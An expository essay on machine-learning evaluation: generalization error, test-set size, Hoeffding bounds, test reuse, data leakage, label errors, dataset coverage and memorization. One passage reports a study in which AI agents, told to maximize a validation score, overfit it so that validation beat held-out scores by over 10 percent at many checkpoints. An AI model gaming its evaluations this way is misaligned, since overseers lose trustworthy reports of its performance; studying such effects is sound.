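# Is generalization error enough to judge a learned classifier when no dataset covers every case?

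## The error of a classifier and how it is estimated

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts emails into two categories, while a program that reads road signs from a car's camera sorts images into a few dozen, such as stop, no entry and speed limits. In machine learning, a developer collects examples with the correct answers attached, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The standard measure of how often the rule will go wrong on new inputs is generalization error, the average loss over all the cases the classifier could meet. Developers estimate it by counting mistakes on examples that were not used in training. A low estimate may not be reason enough to rely on a classifier, because no collection of examples contains every kind of case.

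### Labels, losses and the distribution of cases

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, meaning its correct category. The algorithm learns from a set of examples called the training set. The standard framework, described in *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), assumes that examples are drawn from a probability distribution P. This distribution gives how often each kind of input occurs and how often a given input has a given label.

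The same input can have different labels, because people who label data make mistakes and some categories overlap. One of von Luxburg and Schölkopf's examples is guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60 percent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then every rule errs on at least 40 percent of the people of that height. So a classifier can have a generalization error well above zero even though no better classifier exists.

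The framework assumes almost nothing about the shape of P, but it does assume that each example is drawn independently from P and that P stays the same throughout. This strong assumption is called random sampling, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). A large collection of handwritten digits from many different people fits it well. Drug discovery fits it badly, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, because testing a compound is expensive and chemists choose carefully which ones to test, so the compounds with known labels are nothing like a random sample. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) point out in their textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* that the assumption is hard to do without. Data from one distribution carry no information about a different one unless something connects the two, and the cases that arise in use may well come from a different distribution.

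A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the correct label is y. The simplest one for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states explicitly that the people who build the classifier choose the loss function. Under the zero-one loss, reading a stop sign as a speed limit counts the same as reading a limit of 50 as a limit of 60. A developer who cares about the difference can choose a loss function that assigns a larger loss to the first mistake. An ordinary error rate, though, is an average of zero-one losses, so it counts both mistakes equally.

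### Generalization error as an integral

With these pieces in place, the generalization error of a classifier f is

R(f) = ∫ L(f(x), y) dP(x, y)

The generalization error R(f), also called the risk of f, is the average loss of f over all possible pairs of an input x and its correct label y, with each pair weighted by its probability. If there were only finitely many possible pairs, the integral would be a sum in which the loss on each pair is multiplied by that pair's probability. The integral extends this sum to a continuum of possible inputs.

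Under the zero-one loss, R(f) is the probability that f gets the next case wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the error rate we would record if we fed the classifier an endless stream of new examples from the same source. Because R(f) weights each case by its probability, a kind of image that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to R(f), even if the classifier gets every such image wrong.

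Nobody can compute this integral for a real task, because nobody observes P. There is no list of every image that a car's camera might record, with the probability of each. Developers have only samples from P. If they knew P, they would not need learning. For two categories, they could use the rule that von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe, which gives each input whichever label is more probable given that input. This rule is called the Bayes classifier, and no other rule has a lower risk under the zero-one loss. Without P, developers can't construct the Bayes classifier or compute the exact risk of the rule they have, so they have to estimate R(f) from examples.

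### Training error and test error

The most readily available estimate is the training error, which is the classifier's average loss on the training set. It requires no extra computation, but it usually underestimates the generalization error because the algorithm selected the classifier for doing well on those same examples.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two students who prepare for an exam by working through past papers. One memorizes every answer. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90 percent of the questions right. The memorizer scores 100 percent if the exam reuses old questions but may be unable to answer new ones, while the second student may still get 90 percent of those right. A classifier can do the same as the memorizer by storing every training image with its label and looking the answer up. Its training error is zero, but it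 may do no better than guessing on images it hasn't stored.

This worry applies to practical classifiers as well as contrived rules. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current image classifiers, often have millions of adjustable parameters, and Zhang and colleagues note that they can fit large collections of examples even when the labels are random. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network that fits them has learned nothing useful for new cases. Yet the same kinds of network often do well on new cases in practical tasks. A classifier with a training error near zero may therefore be very good or worthless.

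Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, also gives a statistical explanation. The law of large numbers guarantees that an average of many independent terms converges to its expected value. For a rule chosen in advance, the losses on n random examples are independent, so their average converges to R(f) as n grows. But when a rule is learned from the examples, each loss depends on the whole training set, so the losses are no longer independent and the guarantee doesn't apply. The training error is typically lower than the generalization error, sometimes much lower. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, add that the problem is worst for complex models, which are the most able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

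The remedy is to set some labelled examples aside before training starts. These form the test set, and the average loss over them is the test error:

test error = (1/n) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of test examples. The training error has the same formula but is computed on the training examples. The classifier is fixed before it is evaluated on the test examples, so their losses are independent draws and the law of large numbers applies again. Under the zero-one loss, the test error is the number of mistakes divided by n. Zhang and colleagues compare the task to estimating the average height in a large population from a random sample, which gives an estimate that is right on average and more precise the larger the sample. The comparison holds only while the test set has no influence on the classifier. A developer who tries several versions and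 keeps the one with the lowest test error has started to fit the test set too.

An algorithm can't learn from examples that are set aside for testing. Where data are scarce, as in much of medicine, researchers often prefer cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts and train ten times, leaving out a different part each time. They measure each classifier's error on the part left out of its training and average the ten results. Every example is therefore used for both training and testing. But the procedure produces ten different classifiers, and the one that goes into use may not be any of them, so it is unclear which classifier's error the average describes.

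### Three uses of one term

Younes answers that cross-validation estimates the average error of the learning algorithm over random training sets, which may differ from the error of the particular classifier being judged. Some researchers reserve the term "generalization error" for this average. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, define it as an expectation over training and test data, and use "prediction error" for the expected loss of a single fixed model. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues use "generalization error" for both quantities, calling the error of a single model the risk and the average the expected risk.

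The expected risk measures how good an algorithm is at producing classifiers from a given amount of data, which matters when researchers compare algorithms. A user of one particular classifier needs the risk, which measures how often that classifier will err. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues complain mildly that people who propose ways of putting error bars on the generalization error often don't specify which of the two they mean. For error bars, the difference is often negligible, but it can be substantial for very flexible methods, such as random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), when the data have many features.

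In a third use, further from the other two, "generalization error" means a difference between errors. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the absolute difference between a classifier's average loss on its training set and its expected loss on P. *The Method of Gaps* (Perlaza and Zou, 2024) defines it as the expected loss minus the training loss, averaged over both datasets and models. Perlaza and Zou observe that practitioners usually judge this difference from a single test set, partly because the training and test data are all they have. They also note that a small difference on one test set does not guarantee a small difference on another.

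A reader who mistakes the difference between training error and expected error for the error itself can badly misjudge a classifier. Suppose a classifier errs on 40 percent of its training examples and has an expected error of 40 percent on new cases. Its generalization error in the third sense is zero, yet it is still wrong two times in five. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the same warning about the phrase "generalizes well", which in their usage means that the training error is a good guide to the true error. The true error may still be large.

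From here on, generalization error means R(f), the expected loss of one fixed classifier over the distribution of cases. The generalization gap is the difference between R(f) and the training error. R(f) is the right quantity for deciding whether to rely on a classifier, because someone considering a road-sign classifier for a car has to judge that particular classifier. Hornung and colleagues use different terminology but agree that practitioners are generally interested in how a fixed model performs.

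### The sufficiency claim and the doubt about it

The sufficiency claim holds that a low enough estimate of R(f) is enough to show that people can rely on a classifier. Everyday practice assumes something close to this. Zhang and colleagues describe test sets as the gold standard for assessing generalization error, and evaluation on them as the bedrock of modern machine learning research. They don't fully endorse the claim, since they also warn that classifiers with excellent test results can fail badly once the data change.

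Yuille and Liu (2018) argue in *Deep Nets* that real-world images vary in so many combinations that a finite random sample may not represent them. They also argue that where failures have grave consequences, as in self-driving cars, testers should focus on the worst cases instead of the average loss. If they are right, a classifier can have a low estimated R(f) and still fail on a very important kind of case.

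A hypothetical road-sign classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images, a test error of 1 percent. Fifty of the images show signs partly covered by snow, and the classifier gets 25 of those wrong.

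## How a test set measures average error without containing every case

The test error of 1 percent already includes the 25 mistakes on snow-covered signs, which are a quarter of the 100 mistakes behind it, so they do not make it wrong. If snow covers about 50 of every 10,000 signs that cars meet, the test set gives these cases the same weight as R(f) does. A defender of the sufficiency claim can start from the fact that a test set can measure an average accurately while leaving out almost every possible case.

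### Why the number of possible cases drops out

Opinion polls work the same way. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate opinion in a country of 100 million about as accurately as in a city of one million. Leaving out most voters does little harm because chance alone decides who is interviewed.

A classifier errs on a random draw from P with probability R(f), so testing it on n independent examples is like tossing a biased coin n times. The number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on n and R(f), not on how many different road-sign images could exist.

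Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The standard deviation of the test error is

√( R(f) · (1 − R(f)) / n )

The standard error is largest when R(f) is one half, where it equals √(0.25/n), and it shrinks as R(f) approaches zero. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many test examples.

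Because the test cases are drawn at random, the developer also doesn't need to know where the classifier is weak. Signs it tends to misclassify appear in the test set about as often as they do on the road. If the test set is missing a kind of sign that makes up one case in 10,000, that omission can change the average error by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the size of a test set

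Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality in 1963 that turns this reasoning into a guarantee. For a fixed classifier, n independent draws and any loss between 0 and 1,

P( |test error − R(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that the estimate misses the true value by t or more. The right side contains only n and t, so the guarantee holds for every classifier and every distribution of cases, even if the distribution is unknown.

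Suppose a developer wants the estimate to lie within one percentage point of R(f) with 95 percent confidence. Then t is 0.01, and the right side must be at most 0.05:

2 · exp(−2n · 0.01²) ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(40) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4

So 18,445 examples are enough. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000 because its version of the inequality bounds the estimate's error in only one direction.

Hoeffding's inequality holds even in the worst case, so it usually gives a larger sample size than necessary. For large n, the test error is approximately normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean about 95 percent of the time. By this approximation, the developer needs 1.96² · 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 examples if the standard deviation is as large as possible, and fewer if R(f) is far from one half. Many popular benchmarks have test sets of about 10,000 examples.

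The road-sign classifier made 100 mistakes on 10,000 images. Substituting 0.01 for the unknown R(f) gives a standard deviation of √(0.01 · 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. Two standard deviations on either side of 1 percent give an interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the low error rate, gives a margin of 1.36 points and an interval from 0 to about 2.4 percent.

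Neither shortcut is necessary. Langford (2005) recommends using the binomial distribution itself to find which true error rates could plausibly have produced the observed number of mistakes. A classifier with a true error of 1.3 percent would make 100 or fewer mistakes on 10,000 images less than once in 200 tests, so 1.3 percent is implausible. Repeating the calculation for other rates gives, as before, an interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

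The 95 percent describes the procedure, not the particular sample. Grote, Genin and Sullivan stress in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that such a guarantee holds only before the sample is drawn. A developer may by chance have drawn an unrepresentative test set, and could not tell this from the calculation.

Ten or twenty thousand random draws are enough to estimate a classifier's average error, so the test set doesn't need to contain every case. But the calculation assumes that the developer fixed the classifier before testing it, that the draws were random and independent, that the labels are correct, and that none of the test items were in the training data. Each assumption fails in practice, and some failures do more harm than others.

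### Using one test set many times

Under a strict reading of the theory, a developer can use a test set only once. Suppose she tests 20 classifiers, all fixed in advance. Each estimate has up to a 5 percent chance of being misleading, so the chance that at least one is misleading may be large. A larger test set fixes this. The probability that any of k estimates is off by t or more is at most 2k · exp(−2nt²), and solving for n as before gives about 33,400 examples for 20 classifiers and about 53,000 for 1,000. The required size grows only with the logarithm of k.

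The harder problem arises when the developer looks at one result before she builds the next classifier. Her later classifiers then depend on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. In a task with two categories, she could recover every label by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rises. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) helped to found the theory of this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, in the worst case, accurate answers to k such dependent queries require a test set that grows with √k instead of log k, so a hundred times as many queries require ten times as much data.

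Ordinary practice seems to do much less harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the harm directly by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a network with different settings, such as the learning rate. They compared the version that did best on a separate validation set with the version that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, choosing on the test set raised average test accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the type of network. In almost half of the runs, both methods picked the same version.

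On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same, the gain was 0.99 to 1.58 points. MRPC has only 4,076 examples, so the test sets were small and chance affected the scores more. The ranking of the networks hardly changed on any benchmark. However, the experiment covers only a single search of 30 random settings, and a developer who adjusts each attempt based on the last could distort the results more. The experiment also does not cover years of reuse by many research groups.

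Older evidence about long reuse of test sets supports the same conclusion. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where participants repeatedly checked their progress on one test set and were ranked at the end on a fresh one. Recht and others built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. Fregonara and colleagues report that differences between the old and new images largely explain these drops, and that the models' accuracy ranking stayed the same.

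Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that reusing a test set does so little harm because successful methods have short descriptions, so they can absorb little information about a particular test set. In one of their experiments, an AI agent that wrote its own training code could submit up to 50 models and learned only whether each one beat the previous best. By the seventh improvement, about 14 million different sequences of such answers were possible. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points on 5,000 examples, compared with 2.4 for the first submission. Agents given only this feedback performed at least as well as those given full scores.

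Deliberate gaming can inflate scores on a reused test set by several points. Allouah and Duchi attacked four benchmarks for language models by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and then merging them according to the feedback. They compared scores on the reused test questions with scores on held-out ones. When the attacker learned only of new record totals, the gap at the 90th percentile of trials was between 2.0 and 7.2 points, depending on the benchmark. When the attacker also saw results for separate tasks, the gap was between 4.6 and 11.9 points. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this kind of inflation. A developer who has looked at the road-sign test set a few dozen times should widen her interval a little, but a score from a contest with large prizes should be checked on a fresh test set.

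### Draws that are not independent

Medical datasets often contain several images of each patient. Hornung and colleagues call such data clustered and note that members of one cluster usually resemble each other more than they resemble members of another. If a developer splits the images at random, images of the same patient end up in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier can score well by recognizing the patient.

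A test set can be large and still misleading. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with brain scans in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*. A scan consists of many slices, and each slice is an image. They gave the subjects random labels, so there was nothing to learn about disease. When they split the data by slice, so that slices from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, the network still reached about 96 percent accuracy on the test set. When they kept all of each person's slices on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is what guessing would achieve.

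Treating clustered images as independent makes the interval too narrow, even when no cluster is divided between the training and test sets. Suppose the 10,000 road-sign images show only 1,000 signs, each in ten frames of video, and the classifier gets either all ten frames of a sign right or all ten wrong. The test then contains 1,000 independent draws, so the interval should be about 0.4–1.6 percent instead of 0.8–1.2 percent. Real clusters usually lie between this extreme and full independence.

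Hornung and colleagues propose making the test resemble the intended use. If doctors will apply a classifier to new patients, it must be tested on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. This accounts for dependence within the data, but it can't help if all the data come from the wrong source, such as summer roads for a car that will also drive in winter.

### Wrong labels and leaked test items

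A classifier's test error measures how often it disagrees with the test set's labels, and a disagreement is a mistake by the classifier only if the label is right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6 percent in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set.

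Errors on this scale matter most for very good classifiers. Suppose that 3.3 percent of the road-sign labels were wrong. A perfect classifier would disagree with all of them and show a test error of 3.3 percent. The actual classifier disagrees with 1 percent of the labels, so it must agree with wrong labels on at least 2.3 percent of the images. Its real error on the test set would then be between 2.3 and 4.3 percent, well above the interval of 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Adding images with labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A developer who wants to establish an error of 1 percent therefore needs a test set in which far fewer than 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

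Leaked test items distort the estimate in a more predictable way. To check the extreme case, Fregonara and colleagues trained networks on the whole test set, and every network reached 100 percent accuracy on both of their image benchmarks. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI agents access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on held-out data.

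Accidental leaks of test data into training data are usually partial. Developers now train many classifiers on material gathered from the web, where test images also circulate. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The researchers looked for test images in that training data and found a median overlap of 2.2 percent across 35 test datasets. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain they detected was 0.6 points.

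Simple arithmetic shows why the effect was so small. If a tenth of the road-sign images had leaked and the classifier remembered all of their labels, its 100 mistakes would fall on the other 9,000 images, so its error on unfamiliar images would be 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent. If half had leaked, that error would be 2 percent. A leak becomes serious when it covers most of the test set, or when nobody can inspect the training data to measure it.

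### Guarantees computed from the training data

*Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound* (Laber and Murphy, 2012) describes clinical trials in mental health that yield too little data for a separate test set. A guarantee computed from the training data would help there. It would also explain in advance why a learned classifier should work, which a test can't do.

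Because the algorithm chose the classifier using the same data, the classical solution is to bound the generalization gap for every function it could have chosen, all at once. If there are M such functions, the argument that covered 20 classifiers gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|training error − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

where n is now the number of training examples. For infinitely many functions, theorists replace ln M with a measure of the richness, or capacity, of the class. The best known is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines can separate three suitably placed points in a plane in every possible way, but never four, so their VC dimension is 3.

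These bounds are useless for large neural networks. A network with 1.65 million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 52.8 million functions. With 50,000 training examples, the formula gives a maximum gap of about 19, which rules out nothing because error rates cannot exceed 1.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a strong reason to doubt that a better measure of capacity would fix the problem. They trained a network of about this size on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set both times, but its test accuracy was about 86 percent after training on true labels and about 10 percent, the level of guessing, after training on random ones.

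A bound that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples must give the same value whether the network learned from true or random labels. To be correct for random labels, it has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points, which makes it too loose to be useful for true labels.

Researchers have since had more success with bounds that depend on the particular network that training produced. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, used a PAC-Bayes bound, which is tighter the closer the trained network stays to a guess made before training. For networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, they guaranteed from the training data alone an error of at most 16 to 22 percent, depending on the network. The measured test error was about 3 percent. This is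 a real advance on a bound of 19, but Grote and colleagues still see no widely accepted theory of why deep networks generalize well. A test on 10,000 fresh digits would measure an error of 3 percent to within about a third of a percentage point, without any theory of the network.

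## Whether a large dataset can contain all relevant variation

People call a dataset large enough in three senses. It may be large enough to learn from, meaning that a classifier trained on it reaches a low generalization error. It may be large enough to measure average error, for which ten or twenty thousand random draws are enough. Or it may be large enough for coverage, meaning that it contains at least one example of every relevant kind of case. The road-sign test set measures the classifier's error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and it can do so even if it contains no signs seen through a cracked windscreen.

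In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu argue that for many visual tasks no dataset may ever be big enough for training or testing. Their argument is strong if the dataset must cover every case, but much weaker if it only has to measure average error. Whether the argument holds for training depends on how well classifiers handle combinations missing from their training data.

### The combinatorial argument

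Yuille and Liu start from the way computer graphics makes a picture. To render an object, a program needs to know where the camera is, how the light falls, what texture the surface has, and so on. They count 13 such parameters for a single object in a limited range of backgrounds. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can produce 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. The argument then runs as follows:

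1. Real images vary even more than this, because real scenes contain many objects, and these can hide parts of one another in a huge number of ways.
2. No dataset comes near such a number. A billion images would be one part in 10³⁰ of the possible images of that single object.
3. Deep networks can interpolate between the patterns in their training data but cannot extrapolate far beyond them.
4. Datasets would therefore have to grow exponentially with the complexity of the scenes, both to train networks and to test them, and nobody can collect that much data.

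The argument depends heavily on the premise about extrapolation. People also see only about a billion images a year, by Yuille and Liu's estimate of 30 per second, yet they recognize a sofa from almost any angle. So a visual system can learn from a tiny fraction of the possible images. Yuille and Liu conclude that current deep networks learn in the wrong way, though they present this part of their paper as speculative.

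Their evidence includes an experiment published in 2016 by Qiu and Yuille, who used a program called UnrealCV to render a room with a sofa. They moved the camera around the sofa while keeping the room the same, then ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector at the time, on the images. The table shows the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when it finds the object and falls when it gives false alarms. The rows give the camera's direction around the sofa, and the columns give its elevation.

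| Direction | Elevation 0° | Elevation 30° | Elevation 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | – | 0.900 | 0.255 |
| 135° | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 180° | 0.769 | 0.588 | 0.148 |
| 225° | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.296 |
| 270° | 0.319 | 0.710 | 0.649 |

The score ranges from 0.1 to 1.0, and the four lowest values all come from the highest camera position. Raising the camera from 0° to 60° sharply lowers the score in most directions but doubles it at 270°, so a tester who varied only one factor at a time could have missed how the two factors interact.

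Yuille and Liu plausibly suggest that the scores may vary so much because the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints. Rendered images also differ from photographs in other ways, but those differences are present at every viewpoint, so they can't easily explain the variation. The experiment is small, with a single sofa and a detector from 2015. It shows that a detector can depend heavily on viewpoint, but not how common such dependence is or whether newer detectors share it.

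Yuille and Liu also concede that some tasks may avoid the combinatorial explosion, which means the argument has to be made separately for each task. They expect deep networks to do very well on medical images because the context varies little. The pancreas, for instance, is always very close to the duodenum. In his lecture slides *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille makes the same exception for computed tomography (CT) scans and reports that networks find pancreatic tumours in them nearly as well as an expert radiologist.

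### Which variation is relevant

A finite set of randomly drawn images can measure a classifier's average error, and the precision of that measurement doesn't depend on whether a million images are possible or 10³⁹. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, Yuille and Liu's shorter version of their paper, published in The Gradient, warns that average results may not be meaningful if a finite dataset doesn't capture the complexity of the problem. That warning is fair when the images are not random draws, or when somebody needs to know about more than the average.

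Whether a dataset can cover every kind of case depends on what counts as a different kind. The figure of 10³⁹ comes from giving each of 13 parameters 1,000 values, so two images count as different if the camera has moved by a thousandth of its range, although nobody could tell them apart. If three settings per parameter are enough, such as low, middle and high, there are only 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations. If all were equally likely, a developer would need about 24 million random images on average to see each one at least once, far fewer than the 400 million used to train CLIP. Ten settings per parameter give 10¹³ combinations, which is again too many for a dataset to cover. The argument therefore depends a good deal on the choice of 1,000 values.

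A developer can narrow the choice by asking where she will use the classifier. A road-sign classifier needs to handle snow in Norway, for example, but not in cars sold only in Singapore. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024) take from medicine the rule that a study's aim fixes the population to which its result applies. A drug trial usually concerns everyone with the disease, and its designers state that population in advance. Elangovan and colleagues complain that the builders of language benchmarks seldom do the same, so nobody can say which texts a score is supposed to cover.

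Within that population, variation matters if it changes the correct label or how often the classifier errs. People can usually say what affects the correct label, which depends on the task, but what affects the error rate depends on the classifier. Raising the camera didn't change the correct label for a sofa, but it greatly affected the detector's error rate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, adds that the groups of cases a learning algorithm treats alike need not match any human category. They depend on how the algorithm represents its inputs, often at the level of quite simple visual features.

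So a list that a person writes down, with entries such as "night", "rain" and "partly hidden", may separate cases whose differences don't affect the classifier and group together cases whose differences do. A developer can check that her dataset covers the list, but this doesn't show that the dataset covers all relevant variation, because she discovers some of what is relevant only by testing the classifier.

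Which variation is relevant also depends on how much harm an error could cause. Yuille and Liu point out that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road. A developer has good reason to treat this as a separate kind of case, however rarely it occurs.

Learning may require less data than even a correct list of kinds suggests. If a classifier could learn the effect of each rendering parameter separately, 13,000 images would be enough to show each of the 1,000 values of all 13 parameters, and the classifier could work out the 10³⁹ combinations from those. Yuille and Liu prefer what they call compositional models, which are meant to work roughly like this. These models build objects out of parts according to rules, so a limited number of parts yields an enormous number of objects. Yuille and Liu leave open whether deep networks can learn to separate such factors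 by themselves.

### Estimating the share of cases that a sample has missed

Once a developer has settled on a division into kinds, she can estimate how much her sample lacks, even if she has no idea how many kinds exist. The quantity she needs is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate:

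missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

A developer can use the images she has to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. Suppose she has n randomly drawn images and draws one more. The last image is of a new kind exactly when no other image among the n + 1 is of that kind. Because the draws are random, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the only one of its kind. The chance that the last image is of a new kind therefore equals the expected share of images that are the only ones of their kind in a sample of n + 1. The share in her existing sample is a close estimate of that chance. On average it is slightly too high, but by no more than 1/n.

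Suppose the developer sorts the 10,000 road-sign images by type of sign, weather, lighting and damage, and finds 300 kinds that occur exactly once. The missing mass is then about 300/10,000, so roughly 3 percent of the signs that the car meets will be of a kind that the test set doesn't contain. There are about 300 absent kinds if each makes up one case in 10,000, but about 30,000 if each makes up one in a million. The developer can't tell from the estimate which is true.

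A missing mass of 3 percent is compatible with an error rate of 1 percent, known to within 0.2 points, because the classifier can be right about kinds that are absent from the data. If it failed on rare kinds in general, it would have failed on most of the 300 kinds that appeared once, but it made only 100 mistakes altogether. The argument behind the Good–Turing estimate also applies to mistakes. The number of mistakes on kinds that appeared once, divided by n, estimates the probability that the next case is both of an absent kind and misclassified. If 60 of the 100 mistakes are on kinds that appeared once, that probability is about 0.6 percent, so the classifier errs on about a fifth of the cases whose kinds are absent. The calculation works only on test data, because a classifier may have memorized the rare examples in its training data.

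In this way, the rare kinds of case in the sample represent the rare kinds missing from it, so the sample can give the right average error without covering every kind. But they represent the missing kinds only on average, so the classifier may always get one of those kinds wrong, and nothing in the sample would reveal it.

The estimate also depends on how the developer divides the images into kinds. If she counts every image as its own kind, all 10,000 kinds occur once and the estimated missing mass is 100 percent. The combinatorial argument comes close to this extreme. If she counts only the few dozen types of sign, the estimate may be zero. Since both numbers can come from the same images, a claim about coverage means little unless it states how the images were divided.

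### Long tails and memorization

Feldman starts from evidence that image and text data have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are common, while a great many are rare but together make up a large share of all cases. If every kind were fairly common, more data would soon remove the missing mass. In his model, each category is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, viewpoint, and whether the bird is in foliage or in the sky. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation in advance, and it may be unable to predict the label for a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one example from it.

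Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next case therefore has about a 17 percent chance of belonging to a kind absent from the training data. With ten equally common labels and no other information, any classifier gets nine out of ten such cases wrong, which is why Feldman gives 15 percent as the lowest error any algorithm could reach here. By the same calculation, more data lowers the chance of meeting an absent kind only gradually, to about 12 percent with 100,000 examples and still more than 2 percent with 500,000.

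What should an algorithm do with an example that is the only one of its kind? Feldman's answer is that it should memorize the label, and he defines memorization precisely. For an example (x, y) in a training set S, it is

Pr[f(x) = y after training on S] − Pr[f(x) = y after training on S without (x, y)]

A value near 1 means that the classifier gets x right only because x was in the training data. Memorizing can reduce error because a single example isn't enough to tell whether it is an outlier of a kind that will practically never occur again or belongs to a kind with a frequency of about 1/n. Memorizing an outlier gains nothing, but memorizing an example of the second sort will probably improve the classifier on all later cases of that kind. To get this benefit, an algorithm has to memorize the outliers too. In Feldman's numerical case, an algorithm that doesn't fit the single examples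 has an error about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

This helps explain why networks often reach 95 to 100 percent accuracy on their training data but only 50 to 80 percent on test data. Differentially private training provides some support. It strictly limits the influence of any one example, which prevents a model from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which the same models scored 98 percent with privacy and 99.2 percent without it on handwritten digits, and 82.7 percent with privacy and 92.8 percent without it on photographs of house numbers. The larger loss on the more varied photographs fits his account, although private training also adds noise, which could lower accuracy for other reasons.

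It is less certain how closely real datasets resemble the model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) accepts that memorizing rare examples is critical to learning from long-tailed data, but finds it unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. It also notes that memorization can be harmful when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea, arguing that memorized rare examples can also help a model combine features. If that is right, one example of a rare feature could be useful well beyond cases of its own kind, which would considerably weaken the combinatorial argument.

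Feldman's account also explains why coverage requires at least one example of each kind. One example may be enough to improve the classifier on a whole subpopulation, and without one the classifier may have to guess.

### What happens when training data come from the whole web

CLIP is a good test of these ideas because its training data are so large. It classifies an image by comparing it with short captions, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the one that fits best. Unlike earlier networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, CLIP also did well on sketches, paintings and other artwork showing the same objects. Either it had learned what a dog looks like in general, or its training data from the web included many drawings of dogs.

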